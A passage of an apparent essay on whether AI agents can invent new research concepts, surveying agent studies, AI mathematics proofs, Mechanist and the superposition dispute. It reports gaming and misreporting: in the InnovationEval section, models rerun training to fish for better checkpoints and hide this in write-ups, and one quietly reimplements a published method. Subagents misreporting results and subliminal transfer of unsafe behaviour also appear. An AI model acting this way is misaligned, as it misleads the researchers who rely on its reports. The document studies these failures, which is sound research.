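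It is unclear why variety helped in one project and not in the other. The later agents ran on a newer model and began with a literature survey, so they may have needed less help to find a good approach. They also worked on failures that already had several published remedies, and settling quickly on one family of methods may do no harm on such problems.

The survey also limits what the comparison can tell us about human ideas because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the teams without a person's idea had read the same human research as everyone else. A researcher's suggestion can't add much if the agent would have found it in the survey anyway. On flattery, 98% of the methods that agents proposed used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-flattering answers. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were essentially the same: to train the model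 to answer under pressure as it does when someone asks plainly. Agents closed 29.4% of the gap on flattery with the survey and 20.7% without it, but each condition was run only once.

So human concepts steered the agents through the published literature. This is partly good news for front-loading, since a theorist who publishes a useful concept may influence thousands of experiments without supervising any of them. A bad concept would spread in the same way. Neither project tested the most important case, a new human concept that agents could not have found in existing papers. The agents in these projects could find good methods without starting from a person's idea, although results from InnovationEval, a test that asks AI for new methods, suggest the opposite.

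Agents can also move away from the literature when asked. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to around 65 out of 100, from around 40, which was about the same as the human ideas. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

Another experiment shows how much a missing concept can limit results. Chen and colleagues reran the search on flattery but restricted the kinds of method agents could use. Agents that could train only on example answers, using any data they chose to build, closed at most 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match the output probabilities of another copy of itself closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. The team that did worst had tried the most methods, so extra searching did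 not make up for a missing tool.

Most methods in the unrestricted run used activation steering, which depends on the interpretability idea that a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Supporters of front-loading hope for this pattern, in which people work out a concept and agents later use it. This evidence comes from one failure and one run per restriction, but it is the best support for front-loading in either project.

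People's choice of benchmarks mattered even more. One team worked on prompt injection, where a model obeys hidden instructions, and had only one benchmark to improve. It closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure, the negative figure meaning that training made the model worse. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks each improved on their own benchmark, but on average none improved noticeably on the others. The agents' results depended on people having defined each failure in several ways at once. Defining failures is concept work, and it resembles the early work on criteria that the argument about verification supports.

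### A new construction in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test of whether AI agents can invent something rather than recombine what people have published. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Its unreleased model had tried about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). For 42% of the 372, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

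One of them is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes as an iconic question about how hard computational problems are. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every variable takes one of a fixed number of values and every constraint links two variables. The constraints are "unique" because the value of one variable determines the value of the other, as in "$y$ is two more than $x$, counting round in a circle".

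Such a puzzle is easy to solve if some assignment satisfies every constraint. A program can guess the value of one variable, follow the constraints to all the others, and try another guess if it meets a contradiction. This method fails if a few constraints have to be violated, because following one of them gives a wrong value, which makes the values derived from it wrong too. The conjecture is that even a very poor solution is then extremely hard to find. More precisely, it is that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most $\delta$ can. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

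To prove this, one takes a problem already known to be hard and turns each instance into a puzzle. If the instance has a solution, it must be possible to satisfy almost all of the puzzle's constraints at once, and otherwise almost none. Such proofs usually write a supposed solution in a highly redundant code, so that a quick random test will expose a false one. The hard part is finding a code and a test that fit the unique constraints.

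Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper on the day of its release. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Specialists would have expected it to use the long code or the short code. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code.

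Other parts of the proof are familiar. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which sorts OpenAI's results by what is new in them, classifies this one as a "new gadget". In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but could not fit them into a full proof. The AI kept the simpler kind of test and changed the noise (the random alterations the test makes). An existing theorem then applied unchanged.

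Reuse of this kind seems to be common in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a trick of Sauer's own in the solutions to two very different problems, but still calls those solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also reuse tricks. Specialists had looked for a suitable code for more than twenty years, so it would be odd to call finding one routine. This proof is therefore evidence against defending the premise on the ground that AI cannot invent.

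### What the choice of an ontology lacks

A better defence is that the AI had a definite goal, because the computer scientist Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture precisely and Lean could check whether an argument proved it. A checker also reduces the time experts lose to failed attempts. If OpenAI's model solves about one problem in eleven, that success rate is remarkable as long as a program can confirm the successes, though it would be a nuisance if experts had to look for them.

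Nobody has written a comparable statement for interpretability. Researchers can't ask an AI to prove that features are the right units because they haven't agreed on what would make a unit right. An automatic checker could confirm that a circuit is faithful or complete, but it couldn't determine which of those two tests matters.

Even mathematicians can end up having a computer check a proof of the wrong statement. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that this happens when someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly. Experts can compare the Lean version of a well-known conjecture with the original, but a claim such as "this circuit explains the behaviour" has no original to compare a formal version with.

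Deciding what to prove is also the part of mathematics where AI has achieved the least. In another reaction collected by Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Nicholas Williams says that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. In August 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". The later results from October are far more impressive, but they answer questions that people had already asked.

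People do not necessarily have to supply the ontologies, however. The statement of the Unique Games Conjecture does not mention a code, but the AI came up with one because the proof needed it. Agents might similarly invent their own units to meet a goal such as predicting, from a model's activations, which prompts will trigger a hidden behaviour.

AI may eventually help with goals that are harder to specify. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because better methods for it might be used to train agents to judge vaguer questions, such as how to scope a research project. This remains a hope, since the methods the agents found did not transfer reliably even from chat to code.

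A team that let agents invent ontologies would have to deal with agents gaming their scores. The alignment study suggests using several different scores and keeping some of them hidden. The team would also have to understand what the agents had produced. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. The theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the proof, but an ontology is less useful if nobody understands it. It could still run an alarm, which only has to go off at the right time, but people could not use it to explain to one another what a model is doing.

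AI can do some of the explaining. Gasarch mentions that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Chen and colleagues required a readable account of every method before their agent could train anything, and Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce ideas people can follow. Readers can check a clearer proof against the original, but to check an explanation of an ontology, they would have to test whether it helps them predict what the model does.

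This approach is inexpensive to try. The whole weak-to-strong search cost about $18,000, much less than a theorist's annual salary. Before assigning someone to spend two years on a new account of features, a group could spend a few weeks writing goals that the account should meet, then let agents attempt them. Even if the agents fail, the theorist will need those goals.

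## Tests that ask AI for a new method or an open-ended finding

Agents can fail even when they have a clear goal. On October 9, 2026, three days after OpenAI released its mathematics papers, the research group Epoch AI published a test in which two leading models had a score to raise and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They made almost no progress.

### Matching a training method the models had not seen

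InnovationEval tests whether a model can come up with a machine-learning technique as good as one that people have recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, as the published technique. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours (the equivalent of running one graphics processor for 3,000 hours) and a strong existing method to beat. The model had to think of an idea, implement it, analyse the results and decide whether to try again, all by itself.

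On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that came from luck, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If luck typically shifts a score by a point in either direction, the best of ten identical runs will score about a point and a half above the average. Both models recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different moments in training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.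 Sol's write-up left them out, so an expert who read only that write-up could not have known about them. Both models also described their mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result. Fable 5 also failed to match it when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

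These follow-up runs count somewhat against front-loading, which relies on AI to carry out what people have already worked out. People had developed the method and written it down, but agents still could not get its full benefit. However, training a language model with an unfamiliar algorithm is much harder than labelling a feature, and papers often leave out details that matter. The runs also tested only one technique, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

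### Handing over a whole research question

InnovationEval had a score, but most concept work has none, so someone has to read the result and judge whether it is any good. Some teams have left this to ordinary peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that the AI Scientist, a system that handles the whole process from idea to written paper, got a manuscript through the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The team submitted three manuscripts and one passed. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three average manuscripts would have passed.

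Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They took a research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, graphics processors and web access to write a paper good enough for the conference. It couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published it. An author of the original paper, who had already spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

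One of the questions is close to interpretability. A language model's "persona" is a stable pattern in how it behaves, such as being cheerful or cautious. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break personas down into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. To get a trait's direction, a researcher trains a copy of the model on, say, cheerful text, and subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

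$$\Delta_{\text{cheerful}} = \theta_{\text{cheerful}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$$

Adding $\Delta_{\text{cheerful}}$ to the original weights gives the cheerful model. If traits are independent, also adding a direction for caution should give a model that is both cheerful and cautious. The agent had to test whether traits combine this way, and whether they affect some behaviour it had not trained for.

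Asking what a persona is made of, and whether its parts can vary separately, is a lot like asking what a network's features are. David Africa, who reviewed the agent's paper, had given defining a persona as an example of formalisation, the second-hardest category in Africa's ranking of research work. But the question is more about control than explanation, since a change in weights can make a model cheerful without anyone knowing which computation it altered. The question also specified an ontology, in which personas are positions in a "trait space", so the agent only had to choose the traits and decide how to measure them.

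The agent picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) for no principled reason, and its results did not hold up when it tried ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. Africa pointed out that this may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. At the end of its paper, the agent conceded that changing weights worked no better than steering activations when both methods had the same capacity. Africa gave the paper 2 out of 6 and said it "basically misses the point of our paper", which was to build a space where people could search for personas and design new ones.

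For the other question, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a tabular-data model becomes less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers. It tried six ideas and dropped them all within fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it settled on a paper claiming that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, had also found that these particular signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6.

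Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.
2. They responded to criticism without imagination, usually by adding caveats or claiming less.
3. They reran individual experiments but never abandoned a failing approach to start again.
4. They had little sense of their resources. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
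5. They lost track of instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

These problems began when the agents' first hypotheses failed and they had to come up with something else. The first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas. Engineering was not the problem either, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines by themselves. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors.

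AI reviewers had already pointed out to the agents many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. One objected that ruling out six hand-designed statistics did not show that no statistic would work, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. If AI can recognise bad research, developers might be able to train it to do better research. But both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive here. Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool when it recommended accepting early drafts.

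Unlike the models in InnovationEval, these agents do not seem to have cheated. They repeatedly dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and when subagents misreported results, the main agent caught the errors. Having no score to maximize may have helped.

Two rejections are not much evidence. The reviewers also had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They required each agent to write a paper, which may have encouraged agents to report a weak negative result where a person would have admitted failure.

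The software around the model might also have caused some of the problems. An expert cited in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, thinks that tighter guardrails would solve some of them. Kirgis and colleagues partly tested this by repeating the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused, and again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

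### Good scores from familiar techniques

In two larger studies, agents seldom invented something new when they could tune what already existed. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues gave seven models 36 tasks, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor or improving how a model trains. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs lasting two to twelve hours each. A program scored every result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting code and an expert's solution.

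Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 0.74. Li and colleagues then had AI judges look for new methods in each model's best solution to each task. The judges found three among the 252 solutions. The other solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques, and Li and colleagues conclude that the agents work more like engineers optimising a system than like independent researchers.

The study did not reward novelty, however, and an engineer who wants faster code will usually use a known trick. Three in 252 would therefore be easier to interpret alongside a figure for human solutions to the same tasks. On separate research skills, models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 for execution but only between 0.47 and 0.61 for "solution framing". This gap fits the premise, but the framing score measures how quickly and how far a run's best result improves, so a good idea that takes a long time to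 implement would lower it.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) makes it harder for agents to score well without inventing a new method. Lyu, Yang and colleagues set 140 tasks across twelve areas of machine learning, none of them interpretability. An agent may change only the component under study, such as the rule that updates the weights, and can't gain by enlarging the model or training it for longer. Its method has to work in at least three settings. The weakest human method on a task scores 0 and the strongest scores 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means the agent has beaten the best known method the researchers could reproduce. If the human methods range from 60% to 80% accuracy, for example, a new method that reached 90% would score 0.75.

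The agents could read the full code of the human methods but were still far from reliably matching them. They were noticeably better at tuning than at inventing, and more computing power or background material alone did not fix this. Human experts who examined the agents' methods found few new mechanisms and often thought the justification was weak. These results are better evidence than the count of three in 252, because here an agent needed a better method to get a high score.

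### Mechanist's discoveries and the concepts behind them

Mechanist is the system that comes closest to automating interpretability as a whole. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to discover mechanisms autonomously. People choose the objective and the criteria for success. One agent then proposes hypotheses, using a map of 13,000 studies of how AI works and a database of 43 million papers from other fields. A second agent designs and runs experiments with a library of 32 existing methods. A third tests whether the results hold when the method, data or model changes, and a fourth decides what to revise. In four case studies, all these agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

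The first case study concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to behave unsafely in a chemistry laboratory, kept only the answers that an AI filter classified as safe, and trained a "student" on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% before this training and 18.3% for a student whose teacher behaved normally. This is worrying for anyone who relies on filtering to make training data safe, but the result describes only behaviour, so Mechanist did not have to explain what happens inside the model to reach it.

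The second case study does examine a model's internals. Suppose the World Cup final is in New Jersey, but a prompt says that James believes it is in Los Angeles. A model may then give the wrong place when asked where the final is or where James believes it is. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist searched for the attention heads that matter most to each kind of question and set them to zero.

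| Heads set to zero | Right about the real location | Right about James's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| One head in layer 4 | 71% | 34% |
| A group of later heads | 21% | 100% |

Wang, Fang and colleagues call these "belief heads" and present the result as part of a mechanism theory of belief. The bottom row might fit a simpler description, in which the later heads just suppress a city that the prompt has mentioned. Without those heads, the model apparently names Los Angeles whichever question it gets. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help distinguish the two descriptions. As with Yavuz's neurons for capital cities, setting the heads to zero doesn't show whether "belief" is the right word for what they do.

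The ontology here is old, since the Mary and John study also used attention heads as its parts. Mechanist did some modest concept work in deciding which kinds of question to compare, though earlier research had already distinguished facts from the beliefs that a prompt attributes to someone. None of the four case studies introduces a new kind of part. The third amplifies the same heads to make a model's answers more accurate, and the fourth finds features in models trained on biological data and steers them towards a desired outcome.

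That is to be expected, because each of the 32 methods already assumes something about what the parts are. A system given tools for finding heads and features will describe its results in those terms. So Mechanist can't be used to test whether AI could invent an ontology. It does show that AI can produce interesting findings with existing ones, as advocates of front-loading hope, while people still have to ask whether a name like "belief head" is right.

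### Why AI won elsewhere

These results seem hard to reconcile with the AI-designed training methods that outperformed people's at Anthropic, or with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Much of the difference comes from what AI had to beat and who judged whether it succeeded.

| Task | What AI had to beat | Given in advance | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a weak teacher | Two people's week of tuning | A score | Program | 0.97 against 0.23 |
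| Open mathematics problems | No known solution | An exact statement | Proof checker or experts | Progress on about 1 in 11 |
| Matching SDPO | A successful published method | A score | Program, then people | At most 15% of the gain |
| Two conference questions | The standard for acceptance | A question | The original authors | Two rejections |

The models in InnovationEval had a score and still failed, so having a score was not enough. The strength of the human work they were compared with probably matters more. Researchers try many training ideas, and those that work are the most likely to become papers. InnovationEval chose a successful paper, so it compared a single project by each model with something like the best of many human attempts. In the Anthropic study of alignment failures, by contrast, the agents had many more attempts than the people. An unequal number of attempts can make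 either side look more inventive than it is.

The number of attempts also matters. If agents could match one in eleven good machine-learning papers, about the success rate of OpenAI's model in mathematics, two attempts would both fail 83% of the time. InnovationEval's clean runs and the shadow evaluations are therefore consistent with agents occasionally doing excellent original work.

Without a score, an agent also has to decide when an idea has failed. In the Anthropic projects, an agent that dropped a good idea too soon did little harm, because others kept searching and a program could detect any success. The agents in the shadow evaluations rejected their most ambitious ideas after small experiments, and nothing prompted them to return to those ideas. Concept work is more like the shadow evaluations, because it can take years to find out whether an ontology is useful, and its first results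 may well be worse than those of an established one.

### What newer models might change

All the models in the clean runs have newer successors. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch AI's capabilities index by late October 2026. *Beyond Final Scores* covers no models newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5's result may also understate what its generation could do, because Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

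Repeating such a test is harder than running a new model on the old task. The runs with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 no longer measured invention, because those models seem to have already been exposed to the answer. A fair repeat would need a paper that was new to them. Kirgis and colleagues plan shadow evaluations on more papers, with models including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The weaknesses seem to be shrinking. Kirgis and colleagues supported their account of poor creative problem-solving with a complex board game at which Opus 4.8 and other models failed to improve over 30 attempts. Epoch AI now reports that leading models since GPT-6 Astra score above the median human on average at the same game. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an older record-holder, while Fable introduced new ideas, according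 to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution to research. AI can speed up research this much without inventing any concepts, but faster progress also means these test results will go out of date sooner.

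AI models still have difficulty with open-ended work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from their own organisation, including planning research projects, and the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported a test of 25 research challenges in which agents had twelve hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target.

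### What a direct test would need

None of these tests directly measures whether AI can invent an ontology for interpretability. The personas question and Mechanist come closest, but the first specified the kind of part to look for and the second provided the tools. A direct test would give an agent a set of networks that existing ontologies explain poorly, and require it to produce a procedure that divides any such network into parts and uses them to predict the network's behaviour.

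The scoring has to be neutral between ontologies. If the testers ask for predictions of what happens when autoencoder features are switched off, an explanation built from features has an unfair advantage. They could instead change the input, or replace a whole layer's activations with those from another prompt, because any explanation should yield predictions about those changes. As in the Anthropic study of alignment failures, the score could be the share of a gap that the agent closes, in this case the gap between the best existing ontology's predictions and perfect ones. An improvement from 70% to 85% would score 0.5. The testers would have to tune the existing ontology with as much computing power as the agent gets, or the agent might win against a weak baseline. They would also need to limit the size of the explanation. Otherwise the agent could submit a copy of the network, which would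 predict perfectly without explaining anything.

*MLS-Bench* already has some of the necessary safeguards, including strong baselines, several settings and limits on model size. Lyu and colleagues let agents change only as much of the code as is needed to implement every established method. That rule works when the goal is a better optimiser, but it would be a mistake here, because a new ontology might be impossible to express in code designed around the old ones.

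To prevent the fishing that Owen and Bye found, testers could keep the final networks secret and accept one submission per agent. Checking whether a model already knows the answer is harder. In *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, models often named several authors of a paper they were not supposed to have seen. Someone replied that the models had probably guessed the well-known team behind earlier work on the subject, and the people who ran the test agreed that their check was not good. A model might guess a well-known team's next concept in the same way.

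A high score would not prove that the parts are new, so specialists would have to decide whether the agent had found a new kind of part or renamed a familiar one, preferably without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed it. They should also try using the parts on a fresh network.

Human theorists would need to attempt the same problems. People took years to develop the current account of how small networks learn group operations, so an agent's failure after six days would mean little by itself. If agents succeed on one problem in eleven, as in mathematics, the test would also need about 25 problems for a 90% chance of at least one success. Kirgis and colleagues could review only two papers in depth, so the specialists' time would probably cost more than the computing.

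A cheaper alternative would be to train a model only on text from before people had a particular concept, such as superposition, and see whether it arrives at the idea. The testers would know that at least one useful answer exists. But the model would miss everything else written since, including most of what has made recent agents good at research, so only a success would be easy to interpret.

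## Superposition: how a human concept guided the field and came to be disputed

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that persuaded them of superposition. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had helped to find that evidence. If the argument is right, a model that reinvented superposition might only repeat a human mistake. Researchers had already spent years building tools to cope with superposition, so the dispute is a good case for judging what human work on concepts can give the field and how much harm a wrong concept can do.

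### A neuron for cats and cars

The evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition by themselves. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents "red" by the activations (1, 1) and "round" by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both properties, so both look polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, and the network stores no more features than it has neurons.

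In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that provided more direct evidence. In it, a car feature appeared to spread into neurons that otherwise detected dogs. The two researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. For example, suppose a dog usually activates one of two neurons and a car activates both. A later neuron that fires only when both are active would detect cars, even though neither of the two responds only to cars.

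If networks use superposition widely, the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common, and a researcher who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the others. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that superposition arises in tiny networks trained on artificial data in which each feature is rare. That left open how often it happens in large networks trained on real data.

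### How superposition steered research

If a network stores its concepts in superposition, researchers have to separate them before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders were meant to do this. Two results from 2023 made individual neurons look very hard to interpret. In a small language model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median autoencoder feature scored 12. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to label neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

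In 2024, Anthropic scaled its autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* quotes the company as basing its general approach on superposition and the idea that concepts are directions. Goodfire, where Cammarata now works, took the same route. Its *understanding and steering llama 3* calls sparse autoencoders the most successful tools of their kind so far and describes using such tools to read and adjust Llama 3's activations.

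The approach had a known drawback. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually left the model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Building a circuit of autoencoder features requires making this replacement at several layers at once.

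Even so, the concept led to useful work. The search for a Portuguese feature and the attribution graph for Dallas both use dictionaries that people built because they believed in superposition.

### Cammarata's rereading

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, reports that Cammarata's team re-examined the two examples and concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while round things lower its activation. Earlier researchers had relied on images that an algorithm generates to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images.

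For the car and the dogs, the team used AI agents to trace the signal and switch off parts of the circuit. They found that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera squarely and look the same on both sides. The car signal picks up this "facing forward" information and continues to later circuits that classify cars and dogs. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads the combination as a hidden car, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the kind superposition requires.

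Cammarata's replacement concept is *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron grows offshoots, and those grow offshoots of their own. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

This explanation could be too easy to apply. Leiphone describes a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If every link only has to seem reasonable, a patient reader could connect almost anything to anything. Cammarata can partly answer this by watching neurons during training, because the links should appear in order. A stricter test would mix inputs from two neurons and check whether judges who don't know about the mixing find chains just as readily.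 If they do, the chains are very weak evidence for the explanation.

The retrained vision models are stronger evidence. Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements from later networks to InceptionV1, without changing its size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1's neurons was therefore avoidable, and a shortage of neurons was not enough to cause it.

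Cammarata also cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of space causes superposition, each of those ten should have responded to several unrelated things. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable but broader, and one responded to curves at angles that had previously taken ten separate detectors. This test is less severe than it looks, because the tiny networks from 2022 used superposition for rare features, and curves appear in nearly every photograph.

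### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata's main figure is that about 90% of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. In recent language models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that it computes from its input $x$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$$

The first factor works as a gate and is close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is very negative. The second can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, so a positive activation pushes the stream towards $w$ and a negative one pushes it away from $w$. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different functions. If 90% of poles had a single function and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have a single function each in only 81%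 of neurons.

Of the remaining poles, about 7% have two related jobs and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says that the numbers change with the threshold. One neuron activates most strongly for the Titanic, but it also activates less strongly for other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one job depends on the weakest activation the auditor counts and how closely related the topics have to be. The result also depends on the tool. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it examined only earlier words and missed that the neuron often predicts "boat" as the next one.

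In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a newer Qwen model with a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these blocks' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss (its error at predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one kind of function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

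Research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict activations. The judge could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison passages were random text, which seldom relates to the neuron's subject. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the judge's predictions. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

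So the descriptions work best for strong activations, and the case for neurons depends on weak activations not mattering much. The 2.9% rise in loss looks less trivial when converted to training compute, as Bushnaq does. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of training compute, as in an early scaling law, this rise is equivalent to training with 44% less compute. That is still a much smaller reduction than Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders.

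### Support from outside Goodfire

Other groups had already begun to find that neurons were better units than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". An MLP block first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used the mixed output to represent the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution then closed the rest of the gap with autoencoder features. On this simple grammatical task, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

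Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but it has a single effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap did this work at Anthropic, so the support also comes from outside Cammarata's company.

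They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although each of those neurons tends to represent something related to the fact. A researcher may therefore be able to interpret every neuron involved and still have a lot of work left to explain the answer.

### What the critics dispute

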